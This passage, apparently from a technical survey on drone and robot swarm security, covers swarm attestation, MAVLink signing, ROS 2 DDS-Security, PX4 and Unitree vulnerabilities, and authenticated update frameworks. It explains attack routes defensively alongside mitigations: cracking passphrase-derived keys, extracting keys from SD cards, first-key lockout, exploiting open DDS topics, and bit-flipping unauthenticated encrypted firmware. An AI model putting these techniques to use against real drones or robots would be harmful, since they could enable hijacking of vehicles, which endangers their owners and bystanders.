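No protocol can reveal drone 15 while the link is down. An attacker who jammed the link to hide drone 15 would produce the same results as the hill. If the groups meet again while PADS is still exchanging lists, the combined list will show 18 healthy drones and 2 compromised ones. A new SEDA run would give β = 17 and τ = 19.

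In DARPA's detailed logs, both groups stop recording each other's heartbeats at the same moment, which suggests a broken link. The second group's logs also show that its ten drones kept hearing from each other, so an attacker is unlikely to have taken one away during the split. The version with a single flag sends fewer messages but doesn't record this evidence.

### What a silent drone may mean

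Suppose the link returns but drone 12 does not respond. Its battery may be flat, it may have crashed, or another hill may be blocking its signal. It may also be on an attacker's workbench, or malware may be preventing it from answering. The verifier cannot tell these cases apart because it receives no response in any of them.

SEDA classifies a silent device as compromised, on the grounds that it isn't working properly whether or not it is infected. Poor radio reception could therefore exclude healthy drones from a mission. PADS classifies the device as unknown, which is more accurate but lets an infected drone avoid being classified as compromised by staying out of range. The operator then has to decide how to treat unknown drones (see the section on zero-trust access decisions).

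An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several missed heartbeats in a row. Suppose each drone sends one heartbeat a minute and 1 per cent of healthy drones' heartbeats get lost independently of one another:

| Missed heartbeats before an alarm | False alarms, 20 drones | False alarms, 1,000 drones | Longest unnoticed absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 an hour | 600 an hour | Just under 1 minute |
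| 2 | 1 every 8 hours | 6 an hour | Just under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1 every 5 weeks | 1 every 17 hours | Just under 3 minutes |

DARPA's flag changes after a single miss, so at this loss rate the chance that 20 healthy drones would go an hour without an alarm is about 1 in 170,000. Ibrahim and colleagues accept false alarms because their priority is to avoid overlooking a capture.

A higher threshold gives the attacker more time. If someone can copy a drone's keys in two minutes, waiting for three missed heartbeats is too long. Real heartbeat losses also tend to come in runs, so a higher threshold helps less than the table suggests. A drone that spends ten minutes behind a hill misses ten heartbeats in a row and sets off an alarm at any of these thresholds.

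### Simulations and hardware tests

Almost all the performance evidence for these protocols comes from simulation. The SEDA, SANA, DARPA and PADS papers use measured or estimated calculation times for small chips as delays in OMNeT++, a network simulator. None of the four reports a test on flying drones.

The simulations show how the running time grows with the size of the swarm, but they predict less reliably how the protocols would work in flight. SEDA's simulation used an average delay of 20 milliseconds per link, whereas real drones compete for radio time and may lose messages. The devices in the PADS simulation moved at random, unlike drones that fly in formation or follow delivery routes. Shrestha and colleagues list PADS as suitable for highly dynamic drone swarms, but its results for moving devices come only from this simulation.

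*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes a different assumption, that the verifier is trustworthy. It lets a cloud service attest a swarm without giving the service's administrators control of the devices. Each device's TPM releases a secret only if its PCRs have the expected values, and the device uses this secret to agree on a new session key with its owner. The researchers measured calculation times on a Raspberry Pi 4 and then simulated 100,000 devices in a tree with four children per device, where a run took about 2.1 seconds. They designed the protocol for internet-connected devices in general and did not test it on drones.

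DIAT's formation flights came closer to a real swarm. But its evidence covers only the data that one drone requests from another, so it doesn't give an operator a report on the whole swarm.

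## Authenticating commands and sensor messages

Attestation can show an operator that every drone in a swarm runs approved software, but that software still obeys any command it accepts as genuine. By default, PX4 and ArduPilot accept MAVLink commands from anyone who can reach the drone by radio or over a network. ROS 2 programs also exchange sensor data and movement commands with any other program on the same network by default. Owners can block unauthorized senders by enabling MAVLink signing on PX4 and ArduPilot, and DDS-Security on ROS 2.

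### How MAVLink signing works

A MAVLink "signature" is really a message authentication code, because both ends hold the same 32-byte key. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, it adds 13 bytes to each message:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Link ID | 1 byte | A number for the radio or cable that carries the message |
| Timestamp | 6 bytes | Time since 1 January 2015, in units of 10 microseconds |
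| Signature | 6 bytes | The first 48 bits of a SHA-256 hash |

The sender calculates

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key || header || payload || checksum || link ID || timestamp)

*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) describes MAVLink's message signing as HMAC-SHA256, a standard construction that hashes twice, but MAVLink hashes only once, with the key before the message. With this simpler method, someone who sees the full hash of a message can calculate the hash of a longer message that begins with the same bytes, without knowing the key. MAVLink avoids this weakness because it sends only 48 of the hash's 256 bits.

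Signing lengthens short messages the most in proportion to their size. A *heartbeat*, which a drone or ground station sends regularly to announce its presence, has a 10-byte header, a 9-byte payload and a 2-byte checksum. Signing increases it from 21 bytes to 34, or by 62 per cent. At 50 messages a second, the extra bytes would take up 11 per cent of the capacity of a telemetry radio that carries 5,760 bytes per second. The added processing time is small, since an STM32H753 should need less than 20 microseconds to hash a heartbeat, compared with at least 5 milliseconds to verify an ed25519 signature.

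An attacker without the key could send random signatures and hope that one is right. Each guess has a 1 in 2⁴⁸ chance, so at 1,000 packets a second the average time to success is

2⁴⁸ ÷ 1,000 = 2.8 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,900 years

Most telemetry radios couldn't carry a thousand signed heartbeats a second. That traffic needs 272 kilobits per second, and *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* puts the radios' usual data rate at 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second.

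The key can be much easier to guess if the ground station made it by hashing a passphrase the owner chose. Anyone who has recorded one signed message can test passphrases against it without contacting the drone. At a billion guesses a second, testing a billion common passphrases takes one second. Du (2024) reported this weakness to the developers in *Some Vulnerabilities about MAVLink Protocol v2.0*. Peter Barker, who works on ArduPilot, replied that a poor passphrase is the operator's mistake, but that the maintainer of Mission Planner, a ground station program, agreed the program should show how strong a passphrase is. Using a random 32-byte key instead of a passphrase removes the problem.

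### Timestamps against replayed messages

An attacker who can't forge a command might record a genuine one and send it again. A receiver therefore rejects a correctly signed message in two cases:

- Its timestamp is older than that of the last message in the same stream, meaning the same system ID, component ID and link ID.
- Its timestamp is more than one minute behind the receiver's own clock.

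Suppose that at 14:00:00 a ground station orders a drone to land, and an attacker records the message. When the attacker resends it at 14:00:05, the drone ignores the copy because it has already received a heartbeat stamped 14:00:04 from the same ground station. If the attacker blocks the original command and everything after it, the drone could still accept the recording for up to a minute.

After a restart, the drone has no earlier messages to compare new ones with, so it depends on its clock to reject old ones. MAVLink recommends saving the time at least once a minute and correcting it by GPS. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, PX4 saves the time only when someone sets the key or shuts the drone down properly, and most people just pull out the battery. A drone whose owner set the key in March may therefore restart with a clock that reads March and accept a command that an attacker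 recorded in June. The first current message from the real ground station moves the clock forward, and the drone then rejects the recorded command.

MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* explains that two ground stations may unknowingly choose the same link ID. If one radio is slower, its messages look old and the drone rejects many of them even though their signatures are correct. PX4's release notes for version 1.18 describe a fix for the opposite fault, in which the drone could accept a message replayed on another link.

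Du also reported that, in a simulator, ArduPilot accepted signed messages with arbitrary timestamps. Barker pointed out that the simulator treats the port Du had used as a USB connection, on which ArduPilot doesn't check signatures. Du then got the same result on a port that should have enforced signing. In October 2024 Barker suggested that a known issue in a MAVLink library might be related, and the discussion ended there.

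### One key with many holders

Anyone who can check a MAVLink signature can also create one, under any system or component ID, so a valid signature shows that a message came from a device with the key, but not which device. PX4 requires components that communicate through it, such as a camera or an onboard computer, to use the same key. An attacker who compromised the camera could then send commands that appear to come from the ground station.

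Someone who captures a drone can extract the key. PX4 keeps it in a file on the SD card, which a thief can read in any computer, even if the manufacturer has locked the flight controller's processor. ArduPilot keeps it with the drone's other stored settings. *AEROSPACE VILLAGE STARPWN CTF Defcon 34* (kore, 2026) describes a hacking competition puzzle in which the organizers supplied a copy of an ArduPilot drone's 16 KB settings storage. The copy contained the complete key, which let a contestant act as an authenticated ground station.

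If 20 drones share a key, compromising that key exposes all 20. MAVLink permits a separate key for each drone, but its standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link. Drones that take commands from each other still need to share some keys.

Replacing a stolen key is slow because neither MAVLink nor PX4 does it automatically. The message that sets a new key contains the key unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could read it if the operator sent it by radio. The operator therefore has to connect a cable to each of the other 19 drones. Each drone must land first, because PX4 refuses to change keys while a drone is armed, meaning its motors can run. Meanwhile, the thief can use the stolen key to sign a message that sets a new key on any parked drone within radio range, locking the owner out.

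The forum thread *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2* discusses using ML-KEM-1024, a post-quantum method, to replace keys by radio on drones that are out of reach. Owners could still set a key by cable. Each command would still carry a short authentication code made with SHA-256 and a 256-bit key, and quantum computers aren't expected to break such codes.

#### The first key

PX4 accepts the first signing key from anyone, over any link, because no earlier key exists to authenticate it. An attacker who sends a key before the owner does can lock out the owner's ground station, and the owner then has to delete the key file from the SD card. An older edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes a safer rule that let the drone accept keys only over USB. Version 1.18 dropped that rule when it aligned signing with the MAVLink standard. Owners should therefore set the key by cable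 before the drone's first flight.

#### Messages that need no signature

PX4 accepts unsigned heartbeats and unsigned reports from telemetry radios on every link, because some equipment can't sign messages. It uses heartbeats to detect when a connected system has disappeared, so forged ones might delay a drone's reaction to losing its ground station. PX4 accepts unsigned reports of nearby aircraft and unsigned collision warnings only on a port the owner has set up for a traffic receiver. Accepting them on other links would let anyone report a nonexistent aircraft and make the drone avoid it.

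Signing doesn't hide a message's contents, so anyone in range can read a drone's position, settings and route. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, a drone with signing on still sends telemetry to ground stations that don't have the key, and ports using the older MAVLink 1 have no protection.

### PX4 and ArduPilot on USB

The two projects disagree about someone who plugs in a cable:

| | PX4 1.18 | ArduPilot |
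|---|---|---|
| Commands over USB | Must have a valid signature | Need no signature |
| Changing or erasing the key over USB | Requires the current key | Requires only the cable |
| Recovery from a lost key | Delete the file on the SD card, or reflash with a debug probe | Set a new key over USB |

Barker explained that ArduPilot trusts the USB port so that people who forget their passphrase can recover their drones, and that its developers regard physical access as sufficient authority. PX4's developers reject any recovery over MAVLink because an attacker could use it too. A thief can defeat either design, because PX4 also turns off signing if someone removes the SD card and restarts the drone.

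PX4's rule helps mainly when a device without the key, such as an add-on module, is permanently connected to the USB port. With ArduPilot, an attacker who compromises that device can command the drone immediately. The rule helps less when the device is an onboard computer, because under PX4 that computer normally holds the key, so an attacker who compromises it can sign any message.

### CVE-2026-1579 and the case for a safer default

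On 31 March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a warning about PX4's open default under the number CVE-2026-1579. Unless the owner has enabled signing, anyone with access to the drone's MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that opens a command shell on the flight controller. The record, CISA's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), credits Dolev Aviv of the aviation security company Cyviation and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, or 9.3 on a newer scale. CISA's *PX4 Autopilot* (2026) lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry among the affected sectors.

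The warning concerns a documented setting, not a programming error or a failure of signing. The record names only one affected version, a build of PX4 1.16.0 for simulators, but the open default isn't limited to that build. ArduPilot's documentation describes the same situation when signing is off. At the time, CISA knew of no attacks that exploited the problem, and DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns* also reports none.

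PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* says the default is intentional because it suits development and testing. Other companies use PX4 as a component in their drones, and the guide says they are responsible for securing the link. If they don't, it says, a stranger could change flight settings, replace the mission, stop the flight or forge a low-battery report that triggers an emergency landing. It also says that nobody has audited PX4's signing code, although experts audited the protocol when it was drafted.

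For years PX4 gave those companies little help. In *Message Signing In PX4*, John asked on the project's forum why nobody had merged a signing proposal open since 2021. A developer answered that there were probably better ways to secure the link.

The best argument for a safer default is that a drone flies the same with or without signing, so nothing alerts a manufacturer that forgets to enable it. Shipping PX4 with a standard key wouldn't solve this, because anyone could look the key up, as with Unitree's shared Bluetooth key. PX4 could instead refuse to arm until the owner either sets a key or confirms that something else protects the link. Developers would have to change one setting, and a drone whose manufacturer forgot to do either would not take off.

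### Encrypting the link instead

PX4's guide treats signing as optional if an encrypted radio or a virtual private network (VPN) already protects the whole link. Encrypting the link also hides telemetry and lets manufacturers use more widely examined cryptography. Barker gave similar reasons for leaving encryption out of MAVLink. Most new boards that ArduPilot supports use the STM32F405, a chip from 2011, and ArduPilot's developers prefer to leave encryption to the radio or network.

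The protection depends on who holds the keys. SiK telemetry radios can encrypt with AES, but *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* notes that all radios in a network share one fixed key, so a captured radio creates the same problem as a captured MAVLink key.

5G encryption protects data only between the drone and the base station, which decrypts it and passes it on. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which a compromised base station altered a command after decrypting it. The drone carried out the altered command while the session appeared normal at the ground station. The paper doesn't claim that every commercial network would fail in this way. A MAVLink signature or a VPN running all the way from the ground station to the drone would have exposed the change, because the base station wouldn't have had the keys.

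### DDS-Security in ROS 2

ROS 2 programs exchange messages through named channels called *topics*. A camera program may publish pictures on a topic that the navigation program subscribes to. DDS helps programs find each other automatically, and it does the same for an intruder's program.

DDS-Security gives each program, or group of programs, a certificate and its own private key. Two of them connect as follows:

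1. They authenticate each other with their certificates.
2. They agree on a shared secret, from which they derive encryption keys.
3. Each checks the other's *permission file*, which the robot's manufacturer or operator has signed.
4. For every topic that both files allow, the sender gives the receiver a key. It then encrypts its messages and adds an authentication code to each one.

The slow public-key operations happen only when programs connect. A second signed file, the *governance file*, sets rules for the whole network, such as whether programs without certificates may join and which topics need encryption.

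A camera's permission file might contain this rule, in simplified form:

| Entry | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | CN=/camera | Applies to the holder of the camera's certificate |
| Valid | 1 to 31 January 2027 | Expires after a month |
| Publish | rt/camera/image | May send pictures |
| Subscribe | rt/camera/settings | May receive its own settings |
| Default | DENY | May do nothing else |

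An intruder who takes over the camera program might try to publish on rt/cmd_vel, a topic for speed commands. The motor program reads the camera's permission file, finds no rule for that topic and refuses the connection. If the intruder adds the topic to the file, the file's signature no longer verifies. With MAVLink's shared key, the same intruder could have commanded the motors.

In DDS-Security's basic setting, every receiver of a topic holds the sender's key for it, so any of them could forge the sender's messages. An optional mode prevents this by adding a separate authentication code for each receiver.

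SROS 2, a set of tools supplied with ROS 2, creates the keys, certificates and signed files. Security is off by default. When it is turned on, the default "permissive" mode still starts a program without protection if its security files are missing. Only the "enforce" mode blocks such a program from starting.

#### The flaws of 2022

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS 2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues reported four vulnerabilities in SROS 2 that could let an attacker gain forbidden permissions or steal information. They modelled how ROS 2 programs communicate and searched the model with a model checker, a program that looks for sequences of events that break a stated rule. They then confirmed the vulnerabilities on simulated and real robots. Open Robotics, which led the development of ROS 2 at the time, acknowledged the findings and added a mitigation to SROS 2.

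If an operator withdraws the camera's right to publish on a topic, an intruder may still be able to present the old permission file, because its signature remains valid until the file expires. This is the same rollback problem that affects signed firmware, and short validity periods limit it. In widely used versions of the standard, programs also exchange permission files unencrypted while connecting, so an eavesdropper can learn which program controls what.

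#### Latency and processor time

DDS-Security adds a roughly fixed processing time to each message, plus time that grows with the message's size. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured this on a medical system over Ethernet and Wi-Fi. On Ethernet, encryption clearly increased the delay for 32-byte messages, but the difference shrank for larger ones, which take longer to transmit anyway. Encryption also reduced the number of small messages the system could send when it didn't group them. Delays varied about as much with encryption as without, which the study attributes to the operating system's scheduling. A robot's joint commands resemble the small messages, so manufacturers should measure the effect on those commands first.

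For video, the amount of data matters more. An uncompressed 1920 × 1080 colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 187 MB per second. If a processor core can encrypt 1 GB per second, encrypting this video takes 19 per cent of its time, and the receiver needs a similar share to decrypt it. Compressing the video first would avoid most of this encryption and decryption work.

Some operators send DDS traffic through a VPN, instead of using DDS-Security or in addition to it. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compared the delays of these combinations, using a million messages for each. A VPN keeps outsiders out and takes less configuration than DDS-Security, but it treats every program inside the network alike, so it wouldn't have stopped the intruder in the camera.

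### Unitree's open DDS channel

Unitree's Go2 robot dog had an unprotected topic, used by a feature that lets owners program the robot. The service behind it gave anyone who could publish on the topic full control of the robot's computer (CVE-2026-27509). Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, reports that he and a fellow researcher found the vulnerability two days after the robot arrived.

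The affected firmware includes versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9 and the EDU edition of 1.1.11, which Unitree sells for research and teaching. Unitree had already hidden the topics in the ordinary edition of 1.1.11, and the attack no longer worked there. Unitree told Laflamme that it would probably not close the channel in the EDU edition, whose buyers need direct access to DDS. As a compromise, each buyer could receive a DDS-Security certificate for their own robot, so that students could program it but strangers on the same Wi-Fi could not.

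Hiding the topics left the dangerous service in place. Within a day of learning that the first attack failed on 1.1.11, Laflamme reached the same code through another vulnerability, CVE-2026-27510. He altered programs stored in the owner's phone app, which then sent them to the robot. Authenticating the app would not have stopped this attack, because the harmful program came from the genuine app. Unitree released a fix in version 1.1.13 in February 2026.

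### Harmful messages from genuine senders

An intruder in a ground station can issue signed commands without stealing the station's key, because the station will sign them along with its own. An attack can also start from a drone. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarizes a talk in which the researcher Nick Aleks used one infected drone to attack other drones and the ground station, which already accepted its messages.

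Even a perfectly implemented check will not stop a correctly formed command that is harmful but allowed by the protocol. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes SMACCMPilot, an autopilot from a US military research programme that aimed to make hijacking impossible. Its developers ensured that it accepted only authenticated, correctly formed commands, but it would still have been vulnerable to a harmful command that the protocol allowed.

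Until version 1.18, PX4 had faults that a sender with the signing key could trigger even if messages were signed. A message could set a multicopter's thrust to "not a number", the value computers use for an undefined result, and all its lift motors would stop. On a radio link that several drones shared, a command to erase one drone's flight logs erased every drone's logs.

A drone can follow the wrong commands even when no attacker is involved. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) cites reports of an ArduPilot drone that accepted fewer mission items than its ground station had announced. Items from an earlier, failed upload were still in memory, and halfway through the flight the drone began to follow the old plan. The paper proposes building the protocol's rules into the software, so that a drone told to expect ten items rejects a mission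 with seven.

A forged GPS signal reaches the flight controller through a genuine receiver, so authenticating the receiver's messages doesn't reveal the forgery. Europe's Galileo satellites now add authentication data to their civilian signals. According to PX4's release notes, PX4 has been able to display jamming, spoofing and authentication reports from some receivers since version 1.17. But an attacker can rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay, which would make the calculated position wrong even though the data is still authentic.

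A receiver therefore has to check a message's content as well as its sender. The flight controller can enforce altitude and speed limits that no command overrides. A receiver can also require evidence about the sender's software. The survey of ROS 2 middleware lists a 2024 proposal, DDS Security+, that adds TPM-based attestation to DDS, so a receiver could refuse a program that has a valid certificate but runs on an altered computer. Other systems look for signs of a hijacked connection, for example in the timing of its packets (see the section on zero-trust access decisions).

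## Authenticated software updates

Attackers can use a ground station's update system to install malware that can send commands with valid signatures. In late October 2026, attackers broke into the network of Quantum Systems, a drone manufacturer near Munich. Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı*, citing Der Spiegel's security sources, reports that they planted malware in an update for QBase, the ground station program that customers use to plan missions. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, suspended flights of all the company's drones.

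### The QBase update

Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026), also citing Der Spiegel, dates the suspension to October. Quantum Systems confirmed the attack on 12 November. By the next day the drones were flying again, and Germany was the only customer to have suspended them, according to a Reuters report summarized in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Виробник дронів Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки на сервер оновлень ПЗ QBase* (2026).

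The company said that operating its unmanned systems posed no risk to users, but press reports make the incident look more serious. Коммерсантъ's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026), citing the Financial Times and Der Spiegel, reports that the false update reached servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, where a check found it.

Both accounts can be true. The company made its statement in November, after containing the attack, and a file on a customer's server does no harm until somebody installs it. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, notes that nobody has confirmed an infection aboard a drone and that the number of customers who installed the file is unknown.

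The most important unknown is whether the file carried a valid signature:

- If it did, the attackers had either obtained the use of a signing key or altered the program before the company signed it. A signature check would have accepted the file as genuine.
- If it did not, and QBase checks signatures, the program would have refused the file. This would fit the company's assurance.
- If QBase doesn't check signatures, any customer who installed the update may have run the malware.

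The German suspension doesn't show which of the three cases applies, because a cautious commander would ground the fleet in all of them until investigators had examined the file. Federalna lists Germany's military counter-intelligence service and two civilian federal agencies among the investigators, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum* (2026) reports that a prosecutor general is also investigating.

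### Four attacks on a single signature

In the simplest update system, the manufacturer signs each file with one private key, and the robot installs any file whose signature verifies. This stops an attacker who only swaps the file on the server, but four other attacks still work.

An attacker with a stolen key can sign malware for the whole fleet. The manufacturer then has to instruct its robots to stop trusting the key. If the robots accept revocation instructions signed with that same key, the attacker can issue them too.

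An attacker without the signing key can replay an old version of the software that has a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. This works on flight controllers that have no anti-rollback check.

An attacker who controls the server or the network can *freeze updates* by telling the robot that it already has the latest version. The robot never gets the fix for a known flaw, and signature checks don't catch the attack because nothing the robot receives has an invalid signature.

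The attacker can also deliver *mismatched components*, which are genuine and correctly signed but incompatible. Suppose a new release changes the unit for speed commands from centimetres to metres per second, on both the onboard computer and the flight controller. If only the flight controller gets the new software, the onboard computer will still send "200" to request 2 metres per second, and the flight controller will read it as 200 metres per second.

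### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, divides the authority to publish an update among several keys, so that a robot can remain safe after an attacker steals some of them. Justin Samuel, Justin Cappos and colleagues published the design in 2010. It has four main roles, each of which signs its own small file:

| Role | Content of its file | Usual place for its keys |
|---|---|---|
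| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline, with several people |
| Targets | The name, length and hash of each update | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets file | Online or offline |
| Timestamp | The version of the latest snapshot file | Online |

Every file has a version number and an expiry date. A robot leaves the factory with a trusted root file and checks for updates as follows:

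1. It downloads each newer root file in turn. Enough keys from the previous root file and enough keys from the new one must have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and that the version is no lower than the last one it saw.
3. It downloads the snapshot file named there. No targets file may have gone back to a lower version.
4. It downloads the targets file, then the update itself, and compares the update's length and hash with the signed values.

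The number of keys that must sign is the *threshold*. Suppose each key has a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. A manufacturer with a single key faces a 2 per cent risk of forgery. With three keys and a threshold of two, the risk is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12 per cent, and the manufacturer can lose one key and still publish updates. Requiring all three signatures would reduce the risk to 0.0008 per cent, but then one lost key would stop every update until the root keys authorized a replacement.

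These figures hold only if the keys are independent. Three keys kept in the same safe are little more secure than one. Requiring signatures from three engineers also adds little security if they all sign whatever the build server sends them. In 2020, intruders altered the build system of the software company SolarWinds. The company signed the altered software, and about 18,000 customers received it.

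#### TUF against the four attacks

The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is. The server needs the timestamp key every day, so it is usually the easiest to steal. An attacker who has only this key can hide new updates until the snapshot file expires. Publishing malware requires enough targets keys to sign a new list of updates, plus the snapshot and timestamp keys to announce it.

The manufacturer recovers by issuing a root file with new keys. It can use the same procedure to introduce post-quantum signatures if the robots already have software to verify them (see the section on embedded hardware).

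Version numbers prevent replay attacks. If a robot has already seen version 48 of the targets file, it rejects version 47 even though its signatures are valid.

Expiry dates limit how long a freeze attack can go undetected. If the timestamp file expires after 24 hours, the robot can detect within a day that its update information is out of date. It can then alert the operator, but it can't obtain the missing update. This check requires a clock that an attacker can't turn back.

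TUF's snapshot file specifies which versions of the lists belong together, so an attacker can't combine this week's list for the onboard computer with last month's for the flight controller. But TUF has no record of what each robot has installed or which hardware it contains.

If the intruder in the QBase case controlled only a distribution server, as press reports describe, a program protected by TUF would have rejected the altered file. TUF would not have helped if the intruder had reached the build system before the company signed the file.

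### Uptane's two repositories

Uptane extends TUF with a record of each machine. US researchers designed it for cars, which contain dozens of computers from different suppliers. It divides the work between two repositories, each with TUF's four roles.

The *image repository* holds every approved file, and the people responsible for releases sign its lists with offline keys. The *director* selects which of those files each vehicle should install. Its keys are online because it has to respond to each vehicle individually.

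On a drone, the onboard computer would act as what Uptane calls the primary, which communicates with the servers, and the flight controller would be a secondary. An update would proceed as follows:

1. Each computer signs a report of the software it is running. The onboard computer collects the reports and sends them to the director.
2. The director looks up the drone's hardware, chooses files that work together, and signs a list for this drone alone.
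3. The onboard computer downloads that list and the image repository's list. The name, length and hash of every file must match in both.
4. Each computer verifies its own file before installing it.

An intruder who takes over the director can send instructions but can't add files to the image repository, and is therefore limited to genuine files. Release counters in the repository's list stop a computer from accepting a file older than the one it has. The intruder could still choose genuine files that don't work together, which could bring back the speed-unit problem.

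This protection is weaker on small processors, because Uptane lets a secondary with little memory or speed do *partial verification*, checking only the director's list. An attacker who controlled both the director's keys and the onboard computer could then install malware on the flight controller. A flight controller that can verify an ed25519 signature in about 10 milliseconds is fast enough to check both lists while the drone is parked, but its bootloader must also have room for the verification code.

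### The SUIT manifest

SUIT is the IETF's design for updating small internet-connected devices. Its central element is a *manifest*, a signed, compact document that tells the device what to install and how. A manifest for a drone's flight controller might contain these entries, in simplified form:

| Entry | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 48 | The device rejects a manifest with a lower number than its current one |
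| Vendor and class | This manufacturer, board revision 3 | Other boards refuse the update |
| Component | Main firmware | Sets where the file belongs |
| Size and hash | 1.8 MB, followed by the hash | The device rejects an altered file |
| Install | Fetch, check, copy to flash | Gives the order of the steps |
| Start | Check the hash, then run | Repeats the check at start-up |

The device's update program needs to support only a few commands, such as fetching a file or comparing a hash. The manufacturer can change the installation procedure by signing a different manifest, without replacing the update program. One manifest can also cover several components, so the device accepts them as a set.

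SUIT leaves some decisions to the manufacturer. A manifest can carry several signatures, but the device's policy determines how many are required. The basic format also gives a device no way to detect that updates are being withheld, because a device that receives no manifest has nothing to check. A separate service has to inform the device of the latest version or detect that the device is out of date.

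A robot that has been parked for a long time is vulnerable to replayed updates. Suppose it runs version 40, the current version is 48, and version 44 has a serious flaw. An attacker can offer version 44, which is newer than the robot's software. SUIT allows an expiry date to guard against this, but the robot again needs a trustworthy clock to check it.

| Attack | TUF | Uptane | SUIT manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
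| Stolen key | Thresholds and separate roles limit the damage | Theft of the director's keys exposes only genuine files, with full verification | Depends on the number of signatures required |
| Replayed old version | Stored version numbers | Stored version numbers and release counters | Stored sequence number |
| Frozen updates | Expiry dates reveal it | Expiry dates reveal it, and the director sees which version each machine reports | Needs a separate service |
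| Mismatched components | Consistent lists, but no record of each machine | The director chooses a matching set | One manifest can cover the set |

Uptane and SUIT can work together. A company could use Uptane to decide which release each drone gets, and send the flight controller a SUIT manifest with the installation steps.

### Encryption without authentication: CVE-2026-1442

Unitree's robots relied on encryption to protect their updates. According to the CVE-2026-1442 record, an attacker could obtain the material needed to recover the encryption keys. The attacker could then decrypt a firmware package, change it and encrypt it again, and the robot would accept the modified package. The record lists the Go2 and appears to cover all the models Unitree was selling in late February 2026.

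Encryption hides a file's contents but doesn't show who approved them. With shared-key encryption, a robot that can decrypt an update package also has everything needed to make a new one.

Even encrypting an update with a secret key would not be enough to protect it from tampering. Some encryption methods compute the encrypted file as C = M ⊕ K, where M is the original file, K is a stream of secret bits, and ⊕ flips each bit of M wherever K has a 1. Flipping a bit of C flips the same bit of the decrypted file. An attacker who knows where a setting lies in the file could alter it without learning K, and decryption would not reveal the change.

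An attacker still has to get the altered package to the robot, for example by gaining control of the update server or the robot's network connection. According to the record, no public method was known for doing this without the owner's knowledge. The flaw therefore left the security of delivery as the main remaining barrier.

Unitree could fix the design by adding a signature check, but robots already in use would have to receive that check through the old update system. An attacker who intercepted the update could replace it with a version containing the attacker's public key. Owners could avoid this attack by installing the update by cable, from a file whose hash they have checked.

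### One update through a fleet of 500 robots

Suppose a company has 500 warehouse robots running release 47, which has a memory error in its Bluetooth program. Release 48 repairs it.

#### Building and signing

The company builds release 48 from the same source code on two separate machines. If the build is *reproducible*, both machines produce identical files, so a difference in the hashes would show that something had altered one of them. This defends against attacks like the one on SolarWinds, unless the attacker has changed the source code itself.

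Two of three authorized people compare the hash with the one from their own build and then sign the release. They keep their keys in hardware devices away from the build machines. The company then sends the new hashes to the attestation verifier before any robot installs the release.

#### The first group

The director offers release 48 to five robots. The company chooses them to include every camera and motor type in the fleet, because a fault may affect only one. It then widens the release in steps. The chance of seeing a fault at least once grows with the number of robots, by the same formula as for repeated fault injection attempts:

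| Robots updated so far | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of robots | Chance if it affects 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |
| 500 | More than 99.9% | 92% |

Updating five robots first can reveal a fault that stops most machines but will probably miss a rare one. If a fault disables 2 per cent of robots, releasing the update to all 500 at once would disable about ten. Stopping at 50 would limit the expected number to one.

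Waiting a day after each group would also leave the last 300 robots with the Bluetooth flaw for three more days. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, it might be better to wait an hour between groups and accept a higher risk of breakdowns.

#### Downloading and installing

If 500 robots each download a 2 GB release, the transfers total 1,000 GB and take at least 2.2 hours over a 1 gigabit per second connection. A storage server in the warehouse can instead download the file once, in about 16 seconds, and pass it to the robots over the local network. The server needs no signing key, and the robots needn't trust it, because they check the hash and signatures themselves.

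Each robot has two system partitions. It runs release 47 from partition A while it writes release 48 to partition B, so a lost connection or an empty battery does not damage the working system. After writing the release, the robot reads partition B back and checks the hash. If the company sends only the differences between releases to save bandwidth, the robot has to check the complete rebuilt release as well as the download.

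A flight controller may not have room for two firmware images. The Pixhawk 6X has 2 MB of flash memory, which can hold only one 1.8 MB image. The drone's onboard computer can instead keep the old image and reinstall it if the new one fails. If the flight controller loses power halfway through an update, it has no working firmware, but its bootloader survives and can accept another upload.

#### Restarting and checking

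The robot waits to restart until it is parked, carries no load and has enough charge. A drone must also have landed and disarmed its motors. The bootloader then tries to boot from partition B, checking the signatures as it does at every start.

Once the new release is running, the robot performs a *health check* to confirm that the cameras produce pictures, the motor controllers respond and its calculated position matches that of the charging dock. It also has to reach the update server, because a release that breaks the network connection would prevent the robot from downloading a fix. If the robot doesn't confirm success within ten minutes, a timer restarts it, and the bootloader returns to partition A.

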